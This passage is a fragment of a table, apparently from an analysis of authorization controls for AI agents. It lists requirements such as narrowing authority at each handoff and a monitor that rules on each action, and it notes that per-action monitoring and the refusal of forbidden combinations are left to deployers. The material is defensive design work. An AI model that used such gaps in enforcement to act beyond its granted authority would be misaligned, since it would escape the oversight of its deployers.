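| Authority can only narrow at each handoff | Token exchange, which permits narrower tokens but doesn't require them | Partly enforced |
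| Authority is still valid when the agent acts | Expiry times, and AGNTCY's policy check at each call | Partly enforced |
| The monitor decides on one action at a time and records it | None | Left to the deployer |
| The monitor refuses forbidden combinations | None | Left to the deployer |
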